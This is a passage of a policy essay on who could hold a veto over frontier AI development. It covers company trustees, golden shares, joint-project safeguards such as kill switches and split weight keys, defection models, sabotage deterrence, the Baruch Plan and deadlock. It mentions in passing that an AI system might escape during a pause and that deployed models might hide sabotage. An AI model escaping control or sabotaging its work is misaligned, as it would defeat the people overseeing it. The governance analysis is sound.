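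A company could go further and let outsiders choose some of the people who oversee it. A citizens' assembly might appoint two of Anthropic's five trustees. Under majority rule, those two could not block a decision on their own, because the other three could pass it. If the most important decisions needed four votes, the two public trustees could block them together, because only three votes would remain. This veto would last only if changing the four-vote rule also took four votes and stockholders gave up their override.

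A state could also hold a special share in an AI company. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government received a "golden share" that lets it block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI company could require a government's consent before the company released a model's weights. This veto would be hard to remove without the government's agreement, but its use would depend on who was in office. An administration that wanted to win the AI race might never use it for safety, and might use it to demand favours. An American share would give foreigners no say, though several states could in theory hold one jointly.

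Legislators could also give outsiders the right to sue. Since 1970, the US Clean Air Act has let private citizens sue polluters even if they own no shares in them. An AI law could let anyone go to court if a company released a model without its safety committee's approval. This would help most where the duty was clear, such as getting a signature before release. Judges would struggle with a broad duty to benefit humanity, and rivals might file suits to delay a competitor's product. A lawsuit filed after the release of open weights would come too late to retrieve them.

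### Company guardians and the public

The main criticism of these arrangements is that they entrust oversight to guardians rather than to the public. OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees may be able and honest, but the companies chose the first of them, and most people whom AI will affect have never heard of them and cannot vote them out. Americans in Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll preferred to have scientific bodies or regulators decide rather than the companies. Guardians selected by a company will also tend to share its basic assumptions, including that it should be building frontier AI at all.

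The best reply is that these bodies already exist and can act quickly. A global assembly would take years to set up and would still lack legal force of its own. The chair of OpenAI's committee already hears what the company's directors hear, and the committee could in principle halt a release on the day a test went badly. Guardians with access to confidential results can also judge a model the public cannot yet examine. Waiting for a more representative body would leave these decisions to executives.

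That is a good reason to keep and strengthen the guardians, but it doesn't make them representatives of the public. An emergency stop needs less democratic backing than permission to build superintelligence, because a mistaken pause wastes time and money, while a mistaken approval could be irreversible. So it seems reasonable to let company guardians stop development on the public's behalf, but much less reasonable to treat their approval as public consent.

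Even a veto by OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trustees would apply only within their own company. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow frontier development on its own, and that most measures to slow it must cover the whole industry.

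## Whether a veto would hold against the leading party

A veto works only if the party it restrains obeys it. When the leading party signs an agreement, it may still need its partners' chips, money and researchers. As it gets closer to AI that would make it decisively stronger than everyone else, it needs them less, and they have fewer ways to punish it. The United States could sincerely promise in 2027 to respect its allies' veto and have good reason to break that promise in 2030. Legal authority alone would not help the allies much. OpenAI's board had the authority to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back as CEO within days after most of the company's employees threatened to leave.

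How strong the leader could become is uncertain. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, describe an extreme case in which the first project to reach superintelligence automates at least 99 percent of the economy, quickly builds an army and disarms all other military powers without bloodshed. They call this speculative and say it depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project can do without outsiders. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that a leader facing nuclear-armed rivals would also have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear, which is technically very demanding. But a veto can fail well before that point, because the leader only has to think it will probably get away with ignoring the veto.

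### A worked illustration

Suppose, for illustration, that the leading party values sole control of superintelligence at 100 and its share under the agreement at 60. If it tries to seize control and fails, it is left with a wrecked project and hostile neighbours, an outcome it values at −50.

With an 80 percent chance of success, seizure is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70, which is more than the 60 from staying, so the leader defects. With a 60 percent chance, it is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, so the leader stays. The two options are equally good at about 73 percent.

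| Chance that seizure succeeds | Value of trying | What the leader does | Loss from failure at which staying would be equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | Stays | 0 |
| 70% | 55 | Stays | 33 |
| 80% | 70 | Defects | 100 |
| 90% | 85 | Defects | 300 |
| 95% | 92.5 | Defects | 700 |

The last column shows why punishment becomes less useful as the leader pulls ahead. When the leader has a 95 percent chance of success, it hardly expects to be punished, so the loss from failure would have to be seven times as large as the prize to deter it. Partners could instead offer the leader a bigger share. At 80 percent, a share above 70 would keep it in the agreement, but at 95 percent the share would have to exceed 92.5.

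The most promising approach is therefore to use safeguards to lower the chance that defection succeeds. Cutting it from 80 to 70 percent is enough here.

### Safeguards inside a joint project

Forethought includes three such safeguards in its plan for an international AGI project. They are meant for a case where the project creates AGI and the United States then takes full control of the data centres.

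The first safeguard is to spread the data centres across the founding countries, with half of the computing power in the United States. An American government that broke away would lose access to the other half. But if the project had ten times as much computing power as its nearest rival, the American half would still be five times the rival's total. Putting more of the computing power abroad would protect the allies better but make the plan less attractive to the United States, where electricity is also cheaper than in most of the other founding countries.

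The leaders of all founding members would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought does not specify whether each leader could use a switch alone. If each leader could, New Zealand could stop the computers by itself, even though it needs three other founders to block a decision in a vote. To decide to use a switch in time, leaders would need reliable information about what the project is doing. The Dutch prime minister might also hesitate to shut down an AI system that Dutch hospitals used every day. A switch would stop only the computers, so the United States would still have its researchers and could start again.

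If it proves technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore keep a finished model locked. This protects a model best before the members have agreed to use it. The researchers would still know what they had learned, and a country with enough chips could eventually train a similar model. Chips that need several states' signatures would help prevent this, because they could also restrict new training.

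All three safeguards have to be in place before the leader is tempted to defect, because adding a kill switch to an American data centre after AGI exists would require the consent of the US government, the party the switch is meant to restrain.

### Chips, markets and a coalition

Allies can also pressure the leader from outside the project. The countries that supply chipmaking equipment could refuse to sell to the United States, or threaten to sell to China instead. MacAskill and Hadshar think a credible threat of this kind, or of war, might even persuade a leading government to give other countries access to its model weights.

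An embargo works slowly because chip factories can keep using the machines they already have, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips remain useful for frontier work for about three years. A leader that expected to become dominant within six months could therefore ignore an embargo, though it would be a real threat to one that was still five years away. Suppliers would do best to use this leverage early, to get safeguards into the agreement.

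MacAskill and Hadshar point out that outsiders would find it harder to restrain a consortium that included the entire chip supply chain. The Netherlands would gain influence inside the consortium, but countries such as Brazil could no longer count on the Dutch to put pressure on it from outside.

Other countries could also close their markets to the leader's AI products. This would hurt a leader that depended on exports to pay for its data centres, but it would matter much less to one that had automated most of its economy and could produce nearly everything at home. The threat is therefore strongest against a leader with a modest advantage, which is also the leader least likely to succeed if it defied the veto.

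Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States. If Japan, Germany and the Netherlands negotiated separately, each might accept weak terms for fear that the others would sign first. Together they could refuse to join without kill switches. They could also threaten to build their own AGI project, keep their citizens from working on American ones, or buy large numbers of chips and pledge to use them only in an international project.

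The United States could still offer one member a better deal to leave the coalition. Members would need to agree in advance on how each would respond, but they might also have reason to break that promise. Forethought concedes that many of these threats look unlikely today. It argues that governments would behave very differently if they feared losing all their power, and that the threats need not be especially credible when the coalition is asking for so little. The second point is persuasive about getting an agreement signed but less so about enforcing it, since giving up sole control of superintelligence is a lot to ask.

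### A model of when states would stay

Aarne and Petrie analyse the same temptation with a simple model of two rival powers that have agreed to limit AI development. Each can keep to the agreement or secretly break it. Once one side detects a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and both race without limits. The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of the agreement to each side, set at 1.
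- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If U(W) is 2, winning is worth twice as much as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W | D) is the probability that the side that defects first wins the race.

Losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth 0, so the expected value of defecting first is U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D), where U(W) is the value of winning and P(W | D) is the chance of winning after defecting. The agreement is stable if this expected value is less than 1, the value of mutual compliance, because neither side then gains by cheating while the other complies, as in the stag hunt.

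For their main example, Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10 percent. Defection is then worth 1.35 × P(W | D), so a party gains by defecting only if its chance of winning is more than 74 percent (1 ÷ 1.35). Fast detection would keep that chance closer to 50 percent, because the other side could respond before the defector had built much of a lead.

Other values can change the answer a lot:

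| U(W) | P(doom) | Defection pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |

The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of 1.5 for U(W), which Aarne and Petrie treat as a compromise. A state that valued every additional piece of territory or wealth equally would have a U(W) between 2 and 10, while one content with its current position would have a U(W) near 1. Most governments may well be closer to the second, but the agreement also has to restrain exceptions, such as an ambitious president with a U(W) of 10, who would defect even with a small chance of winning.

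The figure for P(doom) comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because the respondents' estimates allowed for countries cooperating, while the model uses the risk if they don't. Stability depends on the risk that the leaders perceive, so a government that thought the danger was 1 percent would be harder to keep in the agreement, even if it was wrong.

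The model also helps explain why Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based on verification to be more stable than agreements enforced by the chips themselves. With verification, both sides still have unrestricted chips, so the victim of a violation can respond quickly. If the chips enforce the rules and one side escapes them, its rival remains restricted while the violator advances. But if a verification agreement collapsed, both sides could immediately use their unrestricted chips for forbidden work.

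Aarne and Petrie list several limits of the model. It treats conquest by a rival as being as bad as extinction, though most states would presumably prefer being conquered by humans to being destroyed by AI. Correcting this would make racing somewhat more attractive, especially when P(doom) is low. The model also treats victory and catastrophe as all-or-nothing, and any detected violation ends the agreement. Real governments would have to respond to ambiguous events, such as a refused inspection, and sometimes try to repair the agreement after a small violation.

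The model also implies, implausibly, that defection is never worthwhile if P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), even for a state that is certain to beat its rival. That threshold is one third when U(W) is 1.5. As Aarne and Petrie observe, such a state could give up some of its lead to develop AI more carefully, which would lower the risk and make defection attractive again. A large lead therefore weakens the agreement in two ways, because it raises the leader's chance of winning and may also make winning safer.

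*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why nuclear deterrence may be a poor guide here. In a nuclear standoff, a country that can survive a first strike and retaliate discourages attack, and more destructive weapons strengthen this effect. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the winner dominates the loser completely, so the loser cannot retaliate and waiting is not safe. This conclusion depends on assuming complete dominance. If the loser kept a working nuclear arsenal, the leader would still have a great deal to lose.

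### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might restrain the leader without any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to threaten sabotage against any project that seems likely to give one country control of superintelligence. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It amounts to an informal veto for any state able to disrupt the leader's project. If the United States ignored Chinese warnings about a training run, for example, China would try to stop it.

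MAIM describes what Hendrycks and colleagues think states will do by default, and how to make that less dangerous. They propose an escalation ladder, in which a state begins with limited, covert interference and moves to open attacks only if the rival carries on. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. Governments would discuss their red lines in advance and allow inspections, which would reduce the risk of an attack based on a misunderstanding.

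In the earlier illustration, rivals who could stop a quarter of otherwise successful seizures would cut the leader's chance of success from 80 to 60 percent, and the leader would stay in the agreement. Sabotage could therefore support a formal veto, but only if it stops the project rather than delaying it.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that a veto would hold against the leading party. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a sabotaged model, and a cyberattack is unlikely to disable all their hardware. Even the Stuxnet attack on Iran probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises the essay describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects. The sample of games is small, but a state that expects to dominate the world may accept a delay of several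 months. Attacks on targets unrelated to AI would be a stronger deterrent, but they would also be much more likely to start a war.

It is also hard to tell when a company has crossed the red line. AI's share of research rises gradually, so a company could go from 70 to 80 to 90 percent automation without any one step seeming to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals may not see AI progress clearly enough for deterrence to work. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the argument for them circular. States are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would put the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily.

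Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or carries on and suffers an attack. If the loss is the same, it might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also questions the premise that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since they seem to be only months apart.

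Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that many of these dangers come from the race for superintelligence. Rivals would have a motive for sabotage even if nobody had written about MAIM, and agreed warnings and inspections would make them less likely to panic. An intelligence recursion would let a country that was only months ahead pull away quickly, but it would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to respond. Deterrence can also work when red lines are somewhat vague. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would lead to nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tested that threshold.

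They also argue that deterrence can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A state that went ahead anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable answer to Rehman and colleagues, but it describes something weaker than a veto, because the leader might still go ahead.

The threat could also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten only missile strikes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China probably wouldn't attack a nuclear-armed rival under normal circumstances, but that either might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself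 very quickly. The leading party could therefore ignore the threat for years and then misjudge when its rival had become willing to attack.

Some researchers at the RAND Corporation prefer to reduce the need for such threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Countries that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first. The leader would also gain less from defecting, since it could not dominate them so easily.

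Sabotage gives most of the world no say. China might be able to stop an American project, but Kenya could not. Countries capable of sabotage would also use it to protect their own security, and there is no reason to expect them to consult anyone else first.

### Would the leader sign?

A government that expects to win may refuse to give others a veto. Aarne and Petrie apply their model to this decision by giving the leader a higher chance of winning. If that chance is 80 percent, then with their main figures (U(W) of 1.5 and P(doom) of 10 percent), racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, while the agreement is worth 1. The leader would refuse to sign unless a concession from the other side made the agreement at least 8 percent more valuable. If the leader thought the risk of catastrophe was 20 percent, racing would be worth only 0.96, and it would sign without a concession.

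The agreement in this example treats the two sides equally, which may be why plans for joint projects offer the United States more, such as 52 percent of the votes in Forethought's plan. Forethought also thinks the best American researchers might be more willing to join an international project, and accept its strict security, than to work on a national one.

How much the US government would concede depends on what it expects of AI. If it expects something comparable to electricity or the internet, the main attraction of an international project may be sharing the cost. If it expects AI to improve itself explosively, its allies' threats become more believable, and Forethought thinks an international project is then more likely. But this expectation also makes sole control look more valuable, so the United States could equally decide to go alone.

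The frontrunner might accept a pause more readily than a veto. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. The frontrunner can pause from a position of strength, while the state behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. A pause that both sides observe also preserves the frontrunner's lead. The frontrunner has much less reason to accept a veto, which would let the other side decide when the pause ends.

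The best time to sign a veto agreement is probably before anyone knows who will win the AI race. While the United States and China are close, each has reason to fear losing, so a rule that restrains the winner protects both. The American advantage in computing power makes this argument less persuasive in Washington than in Beijing.

### What governments said in late 2026

France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman urged governments to set safeguards. Amodei asked them to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, find ways to verify what models can do, and set common testing standards. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman also wanted a system for reporting AI incidents. Common standards would make a veto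 easier to operate, but letting other states stop a training run would be a much bigger step than agreeing on standards.

The United States rejected even new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about AI were no reason to pause it or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". But Britain said it would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards.

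The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises China's position as a call for shared global governance. But China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also insisted that countries should be free to choose their AI technology, and encouraged them to promote open-source models. That is hard to reconcile with a veto over releasing model weights, and neither demand would let another country stop a Chinese training run. Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭's Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Any of these three countries could block a Council resolution creating binding limits.

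The American and Chinese positions fit the view that the leading country has the least to gain from sharing control. They are weak evidence for it, because the Trump administration also dislikes international regulation for other reasons, and China gives up little by supporting shared governance while the United States refuses it.

Direct talks between the United States and China have produced more modest results. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed at a September summit to create a channel for discussing AI safety. They met again in Shenzhen in November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control.

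The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Even if both comply, each country's officers will supervise its own systems, and neither country will have a say over what the other builds.

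On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged countries to develop a broader, multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day, he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

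EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres also said countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. A voice is weaker than a veto, since the leading party can listen and then go ahead. A framework that bound the leading party would still need the consent of the United States, whose president had spoken against global AI rules four days earlier.

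## Hold-up and paralysis

A veto can do harm even if the leading party obeys it. A member may block a decision it favours to extract a concession, or the members may sincerely disagree about what is safe until it is too late to act. A payment can end a hold-up, but it will not satisfy a government that expects the project to kill its citizens.

### Nine members and a gain of 90

Suppose nine members could start a joint project worth 90 to them, or 10 each. If all nine must agree, the ninth can still block the project after the other eight have signed. It could demand 81 of the 90, leaving the others just over 1 each. In theory they should accept, since they would get nothing without the project.

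In practice they might refuse, because the ninth member would lose its own 10 if the project collapsed. The outcome depends on who can wait longest. If each month of haggling destroys 10 of the 90, perhaps because an outside rival is catching up, only 50 is left after four months and an equal share is worth less than 6. A member with its own AI programme can outlast the others and will probably get the best terms.

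Every member would like to sign last, so each has a reason to delay. If all nine demand 20 before signing, their demands total 180, twice what the project is worth. The project could then fail even though everyone wanted it.

Under a six-of-nine rule, a greedy member has much less power. If five members have agreed and a sixth demands 50 for its vote, the five can turn to any of the other three, who would gain by accepting 10. But any six members could also split the 90 among themselves, at 15 each, and leave the other three with nothing, a weakness Posner and Sykes call exploitation.

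A member's power to hold up a decision depends on whether the others can replace it. In Forethought's AGI project, the founders can pass a major decision without Australia but not without the United States. In MIRI's draft treaty, neither the United States nor China is replaceable. The Netherlands could hold up an agreement on chips even without a vote, because ASML is just as hard to replace.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

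The best-known attempt to control a dangerous technology without a veto failed partly because one country could veto the proposal. On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities worldwide, and license and inspect the rest. In return, once this system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its stock, then the only one in the world.

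Baruch took most of the plan from an earlier American study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. His one major change, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US government history, was to insist on penalties for violations. The earlier report had left them out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Because any permanent member of the Security Council could block a penalty, Baruch also wanted to suspend the veto on penalties. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said in the speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces.

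Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Baruch wanted a simple majority to decide on penalties, mainly because there could be little time for debate. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a plant from the authority might need only 12 months, or less with secret preparation.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention banning atomic weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first, but the United States wanted working controls before it gave up its bombs. Gromyko also objected that the veto proposals amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). On 30 December the commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The count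 suggests that the Soviet government valued its veto because, under majority rule, it could have expected to lose most disputes about its own conduct.

The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and the Baruch Plan was not adopted. The plan may well have failed even without the veto. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building the bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

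If Gromyko was right, delay itself was useful to the Soviet Union, because it was building a bomb while the diplomats talked. Its refusal was then not an attempt to win concessions, nor simply a sincere disagreement about safety. A country that is behind in AI could do the same by keeping negotiations going while its companies catch up. Zaidi and Dafoe's study of the period, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), finds that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical".

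The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The UN Atomic Energy Commission ended in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) tentatively concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for AI than a single powerful monopoly.

### Vetoes over punishment and vetoes over development

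Baruch stressed that he objected to the veto only where it protected violators. The distinction matters for AI because the same voting rule can block a dangerous training run or protect a state that is conducting one. Suppose a treaty bans large training runs unless both the United States and China consent. If China refuses an American request, the run does not start. If the United States starts it anyway and then vetoes sanctions against itself, the run continues.

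A treaty could give the major powers a veto over what anyone builds without letting them vote on their own punishment. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China both the veto and that vote, and Forethought's plan gives both to the United States.

Without an enforcement veto, however, powerful states may refuse to join, as the Soviet Union did. According to Forethought, the United States also stayed out of the International Seabed Authority because its members would not accept weighted voting.

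A majority vote also does not create the power to punish a violator, which is a serious problem when the violator is a superpower. Time's *Atomic Age*, an article from the period, objected that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably also be immoral enough to refuse punishment.

Some responses to violations don't depend on a vote. Under the American terms of 1946, the authority would report serious violations to all members, and a grave violation might give them a right of self-defence, as Columbia Journalism School's *1946* records. The "protective actions" in MIRI's treaty are similar. Locks on AI chips would be less violent, because a violator's chips would stop working once their permission expired, without anyone having to agree on a penalty.

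### Decision times and the pace of AI

Governments controlling AI would have less time than Baruch thought he had. In February 2026, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) reported that AI systems had solved frontier mathematics proofs. Nesov estimates that a larger successor to Anthropic's Fable model will start training about seven months after the US government restricted Fable in June. The UN commission took six and a half months just to vote on its first report.

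The table uses the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite. The last column shows how much more effective a fixed number of FLOP would be by the time of a decision.

| Time | Example | Gain in training efficiency meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 weeks | US order to Anthropic after it announced wider access to Mythos | Up to 4% |
| 60 days | Intelsat's period for seeking wider support | 20% |
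| 3 months | Suggested lifetime of a chip update | 32% |
| 199 days | UN commission, from Baruch's speech to the vote | 82% |
| 1 year | Guterres's target for a global AI framework | 200% |

These figures measure efficiency, but a model's abilities may improve faster or more unevenly. Progress could also accelerate if AI takes over more of the research. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that in a very fast transition, no government could issue regulations quickly enough to keep up. He compares this to a military campaign, in which commanders in the field have to use their own judgement. The outcome would then depend heavily on who was making the decisions.

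Slow decisions do the most harm when the risky activity continues while the council deliberates, such as the use of a model that is already on the market. Delay is less dangerous when a training run cannot start without approval, because the developer has to wait.

### Is deadlock safe?

People who consider superintelligence very dangerous can reasonably see deadlock as a safe outcome if development stops by default. Members who fail to agree can try again next year, but nobody can undo an extinction. On this view, a veto that blocks ten safe projects may be worth having if it also blocks a fatal one.

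Critics reply that a deadlock may stop only the members of an agreement. Companies elsewhere could then carry on, and the members may lose their lead to a developer who takes fewer precautions.

Deadlock can also block safety rules. Suppose researchers invent a test that reveals hidden sabotage in models that hospitals already use. If making the test compulsory requires unanimity, a government can block the requirement because its leading company would fail the test. A ban on new training runs would not help, because these models already exist.

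People also lose benefits while frontier AI is delayed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that success would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases expected lifespan when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

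The threshold depends heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent.

### How long a delay is worth

Governments can also choose to wait, and a simple calculation loosely based on Bostrom's models illustrates the trade-off. Someone expected to live another 40 years has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying in a given year. If launching now carries a 20 percent risk, that person has an 80 percent chance of surviving it.

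| Risk after a year of safety work | Chance of living through both the year and the launch |
|---|---|
| 20% (no progress) | 78% |
| 18% | 80% |
| 15% | 83% |
| 10% | 88% |

A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about two percentage points. A deadlock would save many lives on balance if it gave researchers time to halve the risk, but it would lead to more deaths if they learned nothing.

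In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI becomes available, when researchers can study the real system. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, then slower but still fast for about a year. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment.

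Bostrom's argument favours a temporary veto over deploying a finished model, whereas the vetoes in MAGIC and MIRI's treaty would stop a dangerous model from being trained. His argument depends on whether researchers can study such a system safely, because the pause might come too late if the system could escape or someone could steal its weights.

Bostrom also includes safety tests in one model, which help explain why sincere disagreement can last. He assumes that a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails a test 20 percent of the time. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, so two governments could see the same results and still disagree about whether to proceed.

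Veto holders might disagree about when to launch advanced AI even if they accepted the same estimate of the risk. By Bostrom's reasoning, people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait decades for a safer one.

Bostrom warns that pauses can backfire. If one comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it matters. Work may move to secret or military projects. Hardware and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. A brief moratorium might also become a permanent ban, and this danger seems greatest if any single member can prolong the moratorium.

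The main limit of the analysis is that it counts only people alive now. If future generations count too, extinction becomes a far greater loss, and Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays could then be justified. In his preface to the forum version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that any overall judgement would have to consider other important factors. Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper, in *Full speed ahead*, as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

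The surgery comparison also leaves out the patient's consent, which is the basis of the case for a public veto. Some people would rather face old age than accept the risks of the surgery.

### Open Global Investment

Some countries may want a veto mainly to secure a share of the benefits. Under Open Global Investment, the model in Bostrom's earlier paper, they could invest instead. One or more companies would develop AGI under their host government's rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. This is close to the present situation, so it could begin immediately, which Bostrom considers an advantage.

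In a fuller version, the United States would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20 percent per country. The company would keep some of its data centres abroad, so that no government could easily seize everything.

Bostrom argues that a multinational project would be slower to set up, need a great deal of public money and face resistance from AI companies. It would also struggle to keep secrets if it employed people from nearly 200 countries. Other projects might also exist, just as the Soviet Union and its allies built their own satellite network, Intersputnik, alongside Intelsat.

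He also doubts that treaties protect foreigners as well as property law does. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue to cooperate on atomic energy after the war. In 1946, Congress cut Britain off from the technology the two countries had developed together. Under American law, a later statute can override even a ratified treaty. The Constitution, by contrast, requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue.

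But compensating a country does not give it control. Bostrom himself describes how the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux in an 1868 treaty, then seized them after gold was discovered there. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, but they have refused the money because they want the land. A country that lost its say over superintelligence might also reject money as a substitute.

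The shares may carry little control even if nobody seizes them. In Bostrom's illustration, one class has 1 vote per share, another 10 and a third 1,000. Suppose a company issues a million 1-vote shares and gives its founders 2,000 shares with 1,000 votes each. A foreign government that buys 200,000 of the 1-vote shares owns about 20 percent of the company but has less than 7 percent of the votes. The founders own 0.2 percent and have two thirds of the votes. Anthropic's founders have a similar but less extreme advantage.

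*Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a comparison of the options on the forum LessWrong, lists the host government and the heads of the laboratories as being in control. Bostrom describes this as a kind of dual veto, because a project needs the support of both. Other governments can vote their shares and regulate AI products at home, but they cannot normally stop a training run in the United States.

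Bostrom mentions a scheme in which nine countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would run only while at least four messages arrived. At least six countries would have to stop sending messages to shut the data centres down. The scheme is meant to protect foreign investors from expropriation. The same keys could serve as a safety veto, though the United States would have to agree to install them.

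Bostrom compares the fairness of his model with that of an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live elsewhere. He estimates that world stock ownership is slightly less unequal than such a project would be. This is a low standard, and a multinational project with votes based partly on population could easily exceed it.

Open Global Investment therefore addresses hold-up better than it addresses sincere disagreement. A country that wants 10 of the 90 can invest instead of haggling, but dividends are no use to a country that expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Bostrom accepts that a plan for pausing AI would need a different model, and that shares alone would not currently persuade rivals to abandon their own projects. The critic Wei Dai objects that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the danger.

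### Remedies and their side effects

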